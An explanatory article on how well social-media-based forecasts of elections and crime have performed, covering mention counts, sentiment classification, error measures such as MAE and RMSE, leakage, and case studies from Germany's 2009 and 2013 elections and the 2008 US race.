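# Predicting elections and crime from social media posts: how reliable the forecasts have been

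## What these forecasts claim and how their accuracy is measured

Social media forecasting uses public posts, mainly from Twitter (X since 2023), to predict offline events. Researchers have tried to predict film revenues, share prices, the spread of flu, elections and crime this way.

An election forecaster may predict each party's share of the vote, the number of seats it will hold, or only the winner. A crime forecaster predicts how many crimes an area will see in a given week, or how high the risk is at each place on each day. Both use the number of posts, their wording and where they were sent from. The simplest election method predicts that a party's share of the vote will equal its mention share, the percentage of collected posts that name it. Methods that analyse wording are more complex. For *Predicting the winner of the US 2024 elections using trust analytics* (2024), researchers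 collected the 101,482 sentences that named Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 87 discussions on Reddit's r/politics forum. A language model then labelled each sentence as an attack on the candidate's character, support for it, or neither.

Crime forecasts mainly try to predict where crimes will happen. Gerber (2014), in *Predicting crime using Twitter and kernel density estimation*, combined tweets from different parts of Chicago with a smooth risk map, made by spreading each past crime over its surroundings. Vomfell, Härdle and Lessmann (2018), in *Improving Crime Count Forecasts Using Twitter and Taxi Data*, predicted weekly crime counts for New York. *Spatio-temporal cokriging crime predictions using social media data* (2025) combined San Jose police records with geotagged tweets, which include the coordinates or place they were sent from.

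Forecasting from social media posts became popular around 2010. Gayo-Avello (2013) recounts in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* that researchers had already linked the volume of web searches to flu, unemployment and car sales, and blog posts to book sales. Twitter then put short messages from millions of people on a single service, and outsiders could collect them through its free API, or data interface. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign had just made social media a normal part of politics. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) reported in *Predicting Elections with Twitter* that the public stream carried more than a million messages an hour, and that a simple count of each party's mentions reflected the result of Germany's 2009 election.

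### From posts to a predicted result

Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, had worked out a scheme for describing such methods a year before the 2013 article. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) uses four headings: collection, cleansing, prediction method and evaluation. Prediction method covers both inferring preferences from posts and adding them up, so treating those separately gives five steps.

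1. Collect. The analyst picks a time window (the dates between which to gather posts) and search terms, usually the names of parties and candidates. Windows in the studies that Gayo-Avello reviewed ran from one week to three years.
2. Clean. This means keeping only posts by people who can vote in the election, removing spam, propaganda and automated accounts, and correcting for groups that Twitter over-represents. The correction usually takes the form of weighting, which counts some people more and others less so that the sample matches the population. Most of the reviewed studies skipped this step altogether.
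3. Infer. The analyst needs a rule that turns posts into support. Some count every mention as a vote. Others use sentiment analysis, the automatic labelling of text as favourable or unfavourable, by word lists or trained models.
4. Aggregate. The inferred support becomes a winner or a set of vote shares, for a district, a state or a whole country.
5. Compare. The analyst sets the prediction beside the real outcome. Even here there is a choice, because the popular vote, the seats and the final winner can diverge, as they sometimes do under the US Electoral College.

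In a hypothetical election with three parties, an analyst collects 10,000 posts, each naming one party, and discards 2,000 that come from abroad or from automated accounts. Of the 8,000 left, 3,440 name party A, 2,720 name B and 1,840 name C. Counting each post as a vote gives predicted vote shares of 43, 34 and 23 percent.

Crime forecasts follow the same steps. The analyst infers the risk of crime instead of votes, aggregates it by neighbourhood and by day or week, and compares it with the crimes police recorded.

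### Forecasts, backcasts and correlations

In *Election Forecasting*, the political scientist Lewis-Beck (2005) writes that to forecast an election is "to declare the outcome before it happens". A forecast is therefore a prediction that someone fixes and publishes before anyone knows the outcome. A backcast is a "prediction" of an outcome that the analyst already knew when building or choosing the method. Gayo-Avello (2012) surveyed the field in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* and found no paper that predicted a future result.

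The practice of making "forecasts" after the vote is older than Twitter research. In *Election Forecasting*, Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien write that the first statistical models of elections produced theirs this way. They hold that a forecast needs lead, meaning time before the event, as well as accuracy. Eleven teams that modelled the 2016 US election had a median lead of 78 days. Nearly all the Twitter studies that Gayo-Avello reviewed collected posts until the day before the vote, so the same procedure used in real time would have had almost no lead.

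Backcasts are useful because nobody can develop a method without past cases, but the five steps involve many choices. Three time windows, two lists of parties and two ways of counting already make twelve versions of one method. If each version had a one in five chance of landing within two points of the result by luck, and the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be $1 - 0.8^{12}$, or 93 percent. Real versions share most of their posts, which lowers that figure, but an analyst who knows the result can still choose the lucky version, even in good faith.

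Many early studies made a different claim, that two series of numbers move together. Gayo-Avello's example is a 2010 study in which sentiment on Twitter tracked polls of consumer confidence and presidential approval, though not polls of the 2008 presidential race. Two series can correlate perfectly even if one is always ten points above the other, a gap far larger than the margin of most close elections. A strong correlation therefore doesn't show that a forecast would come close to an election's actual result.

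### Measuring the error

For vote shares the usual measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual shares:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

Here $n$ is the number of parties, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted share of party $i$, and $y_i$ is its actual share. If the three invented parties win 40, 35 and 25 percent, the prediction of 43, 34 and 23 misses by 3, 1 and 2 points, so the MAE is $(3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2$ points.

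The MAE depends on how many parties the analyst includes. Suppose C loses three points to three tiny parties that get 1 percent each. If the method predicts the tiny parties exactly but still misses A, B and C by 3, 1 and 2 points, the same 6 points of error are spread over six parties, and the MAE falls to 1 even though the method has not improved. For this and other reasons, MAEs from different countries or years are not directly comparable.

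Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that large misses weigh more:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Misses of 3, 1 and 2 give an RMSE of 2.16, while misses of 3, 3 and 0 have the same MAE but an RMSE of 2.45. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for surveying social-media users with large language models, uses RMSE to compare its state-by-state estimates for the 2024 US presidential election with the returns. It also reports bias, the average of the misses keeping their plus and minus signs, which shows whether the estimates lean towards one candidate.

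Some political scientists use RMSE to mean something else. Jennings and colleagues fit a line relating past polls to past votes, then compute the RMSE from the gaps between the actual votes and the line. In their simulated data, one set of polls matched the vote only after its leads were halved. Those polls had an MAE of 8.1 points and an RMSE of 1.7, while polls that matched the vote more directly had an MAE of 3.7 and an RMSE of 4.6. Polls that are wrong in a consistent way are easy to correct if there are past elections to learn the correction from. For a Twitter method tried on only one election, researchers could learn the correction only from the result the method is supposed to predict.

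Winner accuracy is the share of races in which the predicted winner wins. The measure is simple but easy to misread, as two hypothetical races show.

| Actual result | Predicted result | MAE | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 90–10 | 35 points | right |
| 51–49 | 49–51 | 2 points | wrong |

A forecast can pick the right winner and still be far off on vote shares. Among the 2010 US races that Gayo-Avello tabulated, a tweet count picked the winner in Kentucky with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 39.6 points, while a word-list method missed the winner in California with an MAE of 6.3 points. Accuracy can also differ between the national and state levels. The method in an earlier Gayo-Avello study correctly showed Obama winning the 2008 presidential election but wrongly showed him carrying Texas.

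### What a forecast has to beat

These numbers mean little without a baseline, a simple prediction that any useful method must beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) treats comparison with reasonable alternatives as the core of any evaluation. Chance is the weakest alternative, since a coin toss picks the right winner in half of all two-candidate races. A method that gets 80 percent right beats chance but would do worse than always predicting that the incumbent wins, because US incumbents have historically won re-election about nine times in ten.

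For vote shares, Gayo-Avello proposes a baseline that predicts a repeat of the previous result. Suppose the three invented parties won 41, 33 and 26 percent last time. If they now win 40, 35 and 25 percent, the baseline is off by 1, 2 and 1 points, an MAE of 1.33. The tweet count was less accurate, with an MAE of 2. The baseline can't be used for a new party, which has no previous result, and is hard to apply when coalitions form or dissolve. Farrell (2012), in *It's tough to make predictions …*, agreed that incumbency is a better baseline than most of the papers had used, but pointed computer scientists to political science's election models as a harder test.

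Past crime is the natural baseline for crime forecasts, because offences recur where police recorded them before. According to the University of Virginia's *Combating Crime with … Twitter?*, Gerber tested the Chicago method by comparing predictions from tweets and crime history with predictions from history alone, to measure what the tweets added.

### Held-out data and later elections

A model can fit the data used to build it and still predict new data poorly. Analysts therefore build the model on one part of their data, called training data, and use the rest, called held-out data, only for testing. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, only a model's performance on new data can show how accurate its forecasts are.

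The value of the test depends on how the analyst divides the posts into training and test sets. A common way is to shuffle all the posts from one campaign, train on 80 percent and test on the remaining 20. This can cause leakage, in which the model gets information from the test set early or the test doesn't resemble the situation the claim is about. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that a random split can put duplicates in both sets. Duplicates are common on political Twitter, and 19.1 percent of the messages that Tumasjan and colleagues collected were retweets. Posts by the same people also end up in both sets, so a model can score well by learning the habits of particular accounts. The model may also use posts from the last week of the campaign to help label posts from the first, which a real forecaster could not do.

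Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews that reported leakage errors across 17 fields and 329 papers. They also re-examined several papers on predicting civil war that had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is decades old. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

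Even with no duplicates and no shared accounts, a random split tests only whether the model can label more posts from the same campaign, with the same candidates and disputes. It cannot test whether those labels predict votes, because all the posts, training and held-out alike, come from a campaign with only one result. The Reddit study of 2024 reports 0.758 for its labelling model on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how accurately and how completely the model finds each label. This score measures how well the model labels sentences, not whether the candidate with more praise on r/politics gets more votes.

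Predicting a later election tests every step of a forecast. *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections* (Calvo, Pons and Shapiro, 2025) applies such a test to forecasts that project party support from population trends rather than social media posts. Using data going back to 1952, it considers a hypothetical forecaster who fits a model to one election and uses it to predict later ones. The predictions were poor even when the forecaster knew the future demographic trends perfectly. This was still a backcast, because the outcomes were already known, but it was a much more demanding test than shuffling data from a single year.

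Crime forecasts can be tested more often than election forecasts because a city produces new outcomes every week. Vomfell and colleagues used a rolling window, fitting the model to one period, predicting the next, and then moving forward. A method for predicting US presidential elections can be tested on only one national result every four years. Testing it on the fifty states separately adds less evidence than it seems to, because the states vote on the same day, for much the same candidates, after the same campaign.

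## Forecasting votes by counting mentions of parties

The method of taking a party's share of mentions as its share of the vote became well known through the German federal election of 27 September 2009. Tumasjan and three colleagues, all management researchers in Munich, collected tweets posted from 13 August to 19 September that named any of the six parties in the national parliament or a politician covered by the polling institute Forschungsgruppe Wahlen in its weekly popularity survey. They found 104,003 tweets, of which about 70,000 named a party and 35,000 a politician.

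The study compared each party's share of the tweets about six parties with its share of those parties' combined vote. It did not correct for who was tweeting.

| Party | Mention share (%) | Vote share (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 30.1 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 5.6 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 26.6 | 24.5 | 2.2 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 17.3 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
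| Die Linke (the Left) | 12.4 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Grüne (Greens) | 8.0 | 11.4 | 3.3 |

The MAE is 1.65 points, and the count puts the six parties in the right order. (Some errors differ by 0.1 from the gap between the columns because of rounding.) *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2011), the journal version of the study, gives MAEs of 1.1 to 1.7 points for six institutes that published polls in the same weeks. So the tweet count, which cost almost nothing, did about as well as the least accurate pollster and half a point worse than the best.

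The journal version also compares the count with the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on election results. Prices there had missed by an average of 2.12 points in elections outside the United States. Those were different elections, so the comparison is weak.

A small group wrote much of what the researchers counted. Their breakdown covers 69,318 messages from 14,056 accounts, half of which posted only once. The 547 busiest accounts, about 4 percent, wrote 44 percent of the messages, and 84 accounts wrote 21 percent. Some accounts belonged to the campaigns. The researchers found 82 accounts with "SPD" in their names and 57 with "CDU", and more than 80 percent of the messages from each group mentioned its own party.

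Tumasjan and colleagues knew that a few heavy users could distort a count of mentions. On a message board about an election in British Columbia, earlier researchers had found that a few users set the tone and that the party that won an absolute majority received only 27.2 percent of the mentions. Participation on German Twitter was even less equal, so Tumasjan and colleagues called it "all the more surprising" that heavy users had not distorted their result.

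### The same count with other data

Andreas Jungherr, Pascal Jürgens and Harald Schoen had collected their own set of tweets during the same campaign. They kept the messages of everyone who had used a party's name or a political keyword at least once. In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (2012), they first repeated the original count on these tweets, with the same six parties and dates. Their MAE was 1.51 points, slightly better than the original study's.

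The two counts agree less well than their MAEs suggest. For the same weeks, Jungherr and colleagues had 178,825 party mentions and the Munich team 102,666. Nobody could trace the difference, because the Munich team had not explained whether they used Twitter's API, copied web pages or used another tool. The Greens had 8.0 percent of mentions in the Munich data and 14.2 percent in Jungherr and colleagues' data. The first figure was 3.3 points too low and the second 2.8 points too high, but these errors add similar amounts to the MAE because it is calculated without regard to direction. On average, the two sets of mention shares differ from each other by 2.18 points, more than either differs from the election result. The Munich count ranked the parties correctly, but Jungherr and colleagues' count put the Greens ahead of the Left, which had won more votes.

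### Adding the Pirate Party

Jungherr and colleagues then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had a large following in forums, on blogs and on Twitter. Using the same tweets and dates, they recalculated each party's share of mentions and share of votes across all seven.

| Party | Mention share (%) | Vote share (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 18.6 | 28.4 | 9.8 |
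| CSU | 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| SPD | 14.7 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| FDP | 11.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Die Linke | 8.3 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Grüne | 9.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| Piraten (Pirates) | 34.8 | 2.1 | 32.7 |

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{9.8 + 3.8 + 9.3 + 4.0 + 4.1 + 1.8 + 32.7}{7} = \frac{65.5}{7} \approx 9.4 \text{ points}$$

Half of the 65.5 points come from the Pirates' own row and half from the other six parties. Mention shares have to add up to 100 percent, so when a third of all mentions go to the Pirates, every other party's share shrinks. As a forecast, the table would make the Pirates the largest party in parliament, with nearly twice the CDU's share, but they won about 2 percent of the vote.

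Including the Pirate Party raises the error from 1.5 points to 9.4, even though both calculations use the same tweets about the other parties.

Jungherr and colleagues argued that a method is not independent of opinion polls if it needs them to decide which parties to count. In their view, this applies even if the Pirates were left out because everyone knew in 2009 that they would not enter parliament, since that common sense probably came from polls.

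### Changing the dates

The Munich team counted mentions in a window that began on a Thursday and ended on a Saturday eight days before the vote, and they gave no reason for either date. Jungherr and colleagues recalculated the six-party error for other windows, leaving out the Pirates so that only the dates changed.

| First day | Last day | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | 19 September | 1.51 |
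| 20 August | 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August | 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 September | 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 September | 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 September | 19 September | 3.34 |
| 13 August | 27 September | 2.13 |

This objection is weaker than the one about the Pirates. The first four windows give similar results, and a three-day window may do badly simply because it reflects whatever was in the news on those days. However, the longest window, in the last row, has an error of 2.13 points, worse than any of the six pollsters, which is evidence against the defence that longer windows even out such episodes. Its eight extra days are also the closest to the vote, when tweets should be most informative if they track voters' intentions.

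Stopping data collection early did give the method a week's lead on the election, which no other study in Gayo-Avello's review had. But the researchers never gave this as their reason for stopping, and they published after the election, so the result is still a backcast.

### The authors' defence

The Munich team wrote the journal version before the critique, but it contains their fullest argument for why counting should work. They accept that Twitter users are not a representative sample, but argue that the sample doesn't need to be representative. They compare Twitter to a financial market, where prices can be accurate even though traders are not typical citizens. Twitter users see news and opinions from many sources, follow accounts that prove informative and pass on messages they find valuable. The team argues that followers and retweets therefore work a little like prices, and that the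 errors of individual partisans cancel out.

This partly answers a complaint that Jungherr and colleagues made in a footnote, that nobody had offered a causal link between tweets and votes. Yet the forecast makes little use of the proposed mechanism, in which Twitter works as a market in political information. The count weighs a tweet from an account with ten followers the same as one from an account with ten thousand, and it treats a retweet as just another mention. The errors also did not cancel out for the Pirates, who received 35 percent of the mentions but 2 percent of the vote.

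Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues replied directly in *Where there is a sea there are pirates* (2012, first published online in 2011). In Gayo-Avello's account, they answered that Twitter should complement polls, not replace them, and that the prediction method was not the main finding of their 2010 paper. He found this unconvincing and pointed out that the 2010 paper's title begins with "Predicting Elections with Twitter". Gayo-Avello, a declared sceptic, is a little unfair in treating the first answer as a retreat, because the 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter "may complement traditional methods". But even a complement to polls needs a rule for which parties to count and on which dates, and neither of the answers he reports includes one.

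Jungherr and colleagues wrote that "Predicting Elections with Twitter" gave no reasoning for its choice of six parties. But the paper did describe them as the parties "represented in the German parliament", a rule anyone can apply before an election without looking at a poll. The rule can be tested on the next federal election, in 2013, with data from *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion* (Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues, 2017). They bought tweets from the data vendor Gnip for 1 July to 22 September 2013, the day of the vote. They kept 1,390,571 messages from people who used Twitter in German, and published the number that named each of eight parties.

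The same six parties held the seats in 2013. Dropping the other two from the published counts and rescaling the votes to match gives this comparison:

| Party | Mention share (%) | Vote share (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 21.2 | 38.3 | 17.1 |
| SPD | 22.9 | 28.9 | 6.0 |
| FDP | 21.9 | 5.4 | 16.5 |
| Die Linke | 14.5 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Grüne | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| CSU | 9.2 | 8.3 | 0.9 |

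The errors add up to 46.3 points, for an MAE of 7.7. The 2009 rule would have put the SPD first and the CDU third, and given the FDP four times its real share. The collection period was longer than in 2009, but the dates are unlikely to have caused the errors, because Jungherr and colleagues calculated the error day by day for all eight parties and found that no other time span would have improved the forecast.

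Counting only the parties already in parliament avoids an arbitrary choice of parties and excludes the Pirate Party without relying on polls, but it doesn't make the method accurate.

### Attention or support

Counts of mentions can match the vote closely in one election and miss it badly in the next. Jungherr and colleagues argue in the 2017 article that mentions measure attention to a party, which earlier researchers had mistaken for support. A pollster asks everyone for a judgement on the same question, whereas people tweet in reaction to something, such as a television debate, a scandal or another person's message. A tweet reliably shows only that its author noticed the party. Attention and support often go together, since large parties get more coverage and more votes, but they diverge when a party attracts notice for some other reason.

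In the journal version of their paper, Tumasjan and colleagues in Munich write that the number of mentions does not measure sentiment and captures only the "buzz" around a party. Researchers disagree about whether buzz turns into votes reliably enough to forecast elections.

If mentions measured support, they should have moved with the polls in 2013. Polls changed slowly that summer while mention shares jumped from day to day, and the two series showed no systematic relationship, even when the researchers shifted one of them by up to four days. The Greens lost about 0.05 points a day in the polls while their share of hashtag mentions rose by about 0.03 points a day. Mentions peaked on days of political events, and those of the CDU, CSU and SPD jumped on 1 September, when the party leaders debated on television.

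The FDP is the clearest case of a party being talked about because it was losing. On 15 September it failed to win seats in Bavaria's state election, and mentions of it rose sharply. They stayed high through the last week of the national campaign as people speculated that it would drop out of the national parliament too, which it did.

Some German users mark their opinion of a party by adding a plus or minus sign to its hashtag, as in #cdu+, which gives a rough indication of whether the attention was favorable. The FDP received 10,064 minus tags and 2,220 plus tags, while the CDU, which won the election, received 13,143 minus tags and 3,133 plus tags. A forecast based on mentions of candidates instead of parties would have overestimated the CDU by roughly 40 points, because its chancellor, Angela Merkel, drew so many mentions.

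A smaller result from 2009 fits the same reading. The Munich team also counted how often two parties appeared in the same tweet, relative to chance, and took this as a sign of political ties. The CDU appeared with the SPD at 1.23 times the rate expected by chance, second only to its rate with its sister party. For the FDP, with which the CDU wanted to govern and soon did, the figure was 1.04 times. The SPD was the CDU's outgoing coalition partner and its main opponent, so people had plenty to say about the two together, whatever they hoped would happen next.

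The Pirate Party fits less well. In 2013 it won 2.2 percent of the vote but had 14 percent of keyword mentions and 29 percent of hashtag mentions, so the 2009 gap between mentions and votes had returned. But 91 percent of its tags were positive (23,154 plus and 2,261 minus). These users supported the party and wrote about it often, rather than reacting to a scandal. The average user of a Pirate hashtag posted about eleven such messages over the period, compared with between four and five for the CDU.

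If each user counts only once for each party they mention, the Pirates' share of hashtag mentions falls from 29 percent to 14. By this rough estimate from the published numbers, repeated posting explains a little over half of the excess over the party's vote share. The rest is still more than five times that vote share, and must come from who was on Twitter. Jürgens and Jungherr's network analysis of about four million tweets by more than 33,000 users during the 2009 campaign fits this explanation, since they found that the Pirate movement was the most influential group.

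The explanation that mentions measure "attention rather than support" only partly fits the Pirates. Their mentions did reflect support, but from a small, very active group that made up a much larger share of political Twitter than of the electorate. The FDP's mentions came mostly from people who disliked it. The two cases look the same in a raw count, and neither kind of mention is much help in predicting how many people will vote for the party.

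Jungherr and colleagues allow that mentions may sometimes track votes. They studied one uneventful campaign in a country where few people used Twitter, and they expect counts to do better where the same parties dominate online and at the polls. That would explain why mentions of six established parties tracked their votes so well in 2009. But this condition is of little use to forecasters, because checking whether a country meets it takes polls or election results.

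Counts elsewhere have had mixed success. In Gayo-Avello's table of backcasts, counting tweets had an error of 5.58 points for Ireland's 2011 general election and 5.23 points for Singapore's. He calculated an error of 1.33 points for the Dutch senate election that year, smaller than in the original German result. The Dutch researchers still concluded that counting tweets was not a good way to predict an election.

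## Forecasting votes by classifying what posts say

Counting mentions gives praise and abuse the same weight, which is why it overestimated support for Germany's FDP in 2013. The obvious fix is to classify what each post says about a party or candidate and compare the favourable posts with the hostile ones. Researchers first did this with word lists and models trained on hand-labelled posts, and more recently with large language models.

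### Reading one post three ways

An invented post about an invented candidate reads, "Wonderful debate from Smith tonight. I will really enjoy paying his new tax." A person sees at once that the writer opposes Smith.

A word list is a dictionary in which people have marked words as positive or negative. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) used a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. They counted a message as positive if it contained any positive word and as negative if it contained any negative word, so one message could be both. The invented post contains "wonderful" and "enjoy" and nothing that a list would normally mark as negative, so it counts as praise for Smith. The word "will" also counts in his favour, because the list marked the noun as mildly positive and the program could not tell the noun from the verb. This error produced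 thousands of false positives.

A trained model uses posts that people have labelled by hand to estimate which words go with which label. Suppose that in the labelled posts "new tax" is eight times as common in posts against Smith as in posts for him, while "wonderful" is three times as common, and "enjoy" twice as common, in posts for him. For an ironic post containing all three, a simple model starts from even odds and combines these ratios to get $8/(3 \times 2) = 4/3$, or odds of 4 to 3 that the post is against Smith. The label is right because people who mention the tax tend to dislike Smith, not because the model detects irony. If the labelled posts date from before Smith proposed the tax, the model has no ratio for "new tax" and gives odds of 6 to 1 that the author supports him.

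A large language model can classify posts when given only a question, without labelled posts from the campaign. *Analyzing political stances on Twitter* (Ibrahim, Almatrooshi and colleagues, 2024) gave models a candidate's tweet, the candidate's party and a reply, and had them classify the reply as anti-Democrat, anti-Republican, pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. Such a model would probably classify the author of the invented post as opposing Smith, since people usually dislike paying a new tax. If the post stopped after its first sentence, neither a model nor a human reader could determine the author's stance.

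### Do the errors cancel out?

O'Connor and colleagues applied their word list to a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. For each day, they took the tweets that contained a keyword and divided the number of positive ones by the number of negative ones. They smoothed this ratio by averaging it over several days, then compared it with telephone polls. A correlation of 1 means two series move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

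| Keyword | Poll | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| jobs | Gallup economic confidence | 0.73 |
| job | Gallup economic confidence | 0.10 |
| economy | Gallup economic confidence | 0.07 |
| obama | Approval of President Obama, 2009 | 0.73 |
| obama | Support for Obama, 2008 election polls | −0.08 |

The consumer confidence result held for the keyword "jobs" but not for "job" or "economy", and nobody choosing keywords in advance would have had a strong reason to prefer "jobs". The relationship broke down on later data. The approval figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Obama's approval declined fairly steadily through 2009 and any series that drifted downwards would have correlated with it.

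In a harder test, the researchers predicted consumer confidence a month ahead using only earlier data. Forecasts from the tweets alone reached a correlation of 0.775. Forecasts from the poll's own earlier values reached 0.804, and adding the tweets raised this only to 0.810.

In the election data, the number of messages naming Obama had a correlation of up to 0.79 with his support, much stronger than the correlation for their sentiment. But the number naming his opponent, John McCain, also correlated with Obama's support (0.74). O'Connor and colleagues suggest that both counts went up whenever there was election news, and that most of the news in 2008 was good for Obama.

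They knew that their word list mislabelled many messages. They argued that they needed only the overall balance of opinion, not a correct label for each message, and that over many messages "these errors will cancel out". Many later forecasts rely on this argument, and a little algebra shows when it holds.

Let $p$ be the true share of posts that support candidate A, with all the others supporting B. Let $a$ be the share of A's posts that the method labels correctly, and $b$ the share of B's. The method credits A with the A posts it recognises and the B posts it gets wrong, so the measured share $m$ is

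$$m = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose that 10,000 posts are split evenly between A and B, and that the method recognises 90 percent of A's posts but only 60 percent of B's, perhaps because B's supporters use more sarcasm. It would credit A with 4,500 of A's own posts and 2,000 of B's, and so report the 50–50 split as 65–35.

Collecting more posts does not help, because it reduces only random error. Chance moves the measured share by about half a point with 10,000 posts and about a twentieth of a point with a million, but in both cases the share settles around 65 percent.

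The errors cancel exactly when the number of A posts mislabelled as B equals the number of B posts mislabelled as A. Equal error rates do not guarantee this, because the larger side then has more posts mislabelled. If the method recognises 75 percent of each side's posts, it estimates an even split correctly, but it estimates A's share of a true 60–40 split as $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$, which halves A's lead.

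In a footnote, O'Connor and colleagues conceded that classification errors are a problem if they correlate with opinion, for example if some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse. Such correlation is normal in elections, because the two sides use different slogans, jokes and insults.

The same formula explains how a poor labeller can produce a good correlation. Rearranged, it reads

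$$m = (1-b) + (a+b-1)\,p$$

which is a straight line. As long as the error rates stay constant, the measured share rises and falls in step with the true share. In the 90 and 60 percent example it moves half a point for every point of real change. The correlation can be close to perfect while the level is 15 points out.

An analyst who knew both error rates could undo the distortion by solving for $p$:

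$$p = \frac{m + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

With $m = 0.65$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, the correction gives 0.5, the correct share. But it is sensitive to errors in $b$. If the analyst believes that $b$ is 0.7, the result is 0.58, and an even race looks like a comfortable win for A.

### Checking the labels against declared votes

To measure error rates for votes, a researcher needs to know how some of the users voted. In *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, Gayo-Avello (2011) collected 250,000 tweets by 20,000 users from the 2008 US presidential campaign and assigned each user a vote. (The *Literary Digest* was a magazine whose huge 1936 poll wrongly predicted a landslide defeat for Franklin Roosevelt.) About 2,000 of the users had reported their actual votes through TwitVote, a website that asked people to tweet how they voted, and 86.6 percent of them said they had voted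 for Obama.

He tried four methods and kept one that used a word list, counting each user as a vote for the candidate with the better balance of positive and negative tweets. The method's precision (the share of users labelled as a candidate's voters who had declared for that candidate) was 88.8 percent for Obama but only 17.7 percent for McCain.

The 88.8 percent is only slightly higher than guessing would produce. A program that ignored the tweets and labelled users at random, 86.6 percent of them as Obama voters, would have had a precision of 86.6 percent for Obama and 13.4 percent for McCain. It would also have labelled more users correctly overall, 76.8 percent against 61.9 percent for the word list. Labelling everyone an Obama voter would have been right 86.6 percent of the time.

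The published figures imply that the word list recognised about 64 percent of the declared Obama voters and about half of the declared McCain voters. With these rates, the formula gives Obama about 62 percent support among these users, although 87 percent of them had voted for him. The errors did not cancel because there were many more Obama voters to mislabel.

Gayo-Avello went on to backcast Obama's share in seven states, leaving out Montana because he had too few users there.

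| State | Obama's actual share (%) | Word-list estimate (%) | Error (points) | Error after age adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 62.3 | 62.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Florida | 51.4 | 66.2 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Indiana | 50.5 | 64.7 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Missouri | 50.1 | 68.1 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| North Carolina | 50.2 | 66.6 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| Ohio | 52.3 | 59.8 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Texas | 44.1 | 64.4 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
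| Average | | | 13.1 | 11.6 |

The method estimated Obama's share of the vote at 60 to 68 percent everywhere, although his actual share ranged from 44 to 62 percent. It was nearly exact in California because his share there happened to fall in that range, so a study of California alone could have made the method look accurate.

Using the declared votes in place of the labels made the forecast much worse, with an average error of 35.1 points. The TwitVote users were volunteers and may have leaned further towards Obama than other people on Twitter. Still, the comparison suggests that the word list's mistakes improved the forecast by pulling the estimates from a very lopsided sample back towards the middle.

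To see how much of the lean came from age, Gayo-Avello looked up about 2,500 of the users in public records. People aged 30 to 44 made up 54.5 percent of these users but 29 percent of voters. He then weighted each age group by its share of the 2004 electorate, which produced the last column of the table. The adjustment removed 1.5 of the 13.1 points, helped most in Indiana and made North Carolina worse. Weighting by 2008 turnout gave almost the same average.

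Even a poor method of classifying posts can beat a plain count of tweets. Gayo-Avello's later review lists six US races from 2010 in which one team tried both methods. The average error was 17.2 points for tweet counts and 7.6 for word lists, but each method picked only three of the six winners. In Ireland's 2011 general election, a trained model had an error of 3.67 points, about a third less than a plain count, but its developers had used poll data to train it. In the Dutch senate election of the same year, adding sentiment and some polling data to the count raised its error by half, to 2 points.

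### Estimating shares without labelling posts

If labelling posts one at a time causes problems, an analyst can try estimating the proportion of posts in each category directly. Hopkins and King (2010) presented a way to do this in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*. They pointed out that most automated methods aim to classify individual documents, while social scientists usually want to know these proportions.

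It relies on an equation about word use:

$$P(S) = P(S \mid D)\,P(D)$$

$S$ stands for the combination of words in a post and $D$ for the opinion behind it. $P(S)$ is how often each combination occurs in all the posts, which a computer can count. $P(S \mid D)$ is how often each combination occurs among posts with a given opinion, which people estimate by reading a sample of posts and labeling the opinion in each. The only unknown is $P(D)$, the share of posts with each opinion.

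Suppose, as a made-up example, that every post supports either A or B. In the hand-coded sample, the word "change" appears in 60 percent of the posts for A and 20 percent of the posts for B. In the full collection, it appears in 36 percent of posts. If $p$ is the share of posts in the full collection that support A, then $0.6p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.36$, so $p = 0.4$, or 40 percent. The calculation does not label individual posts. It uses the misclassification formula, with the presence of a word in place of the method's classification. The real method solves many such equations at once.

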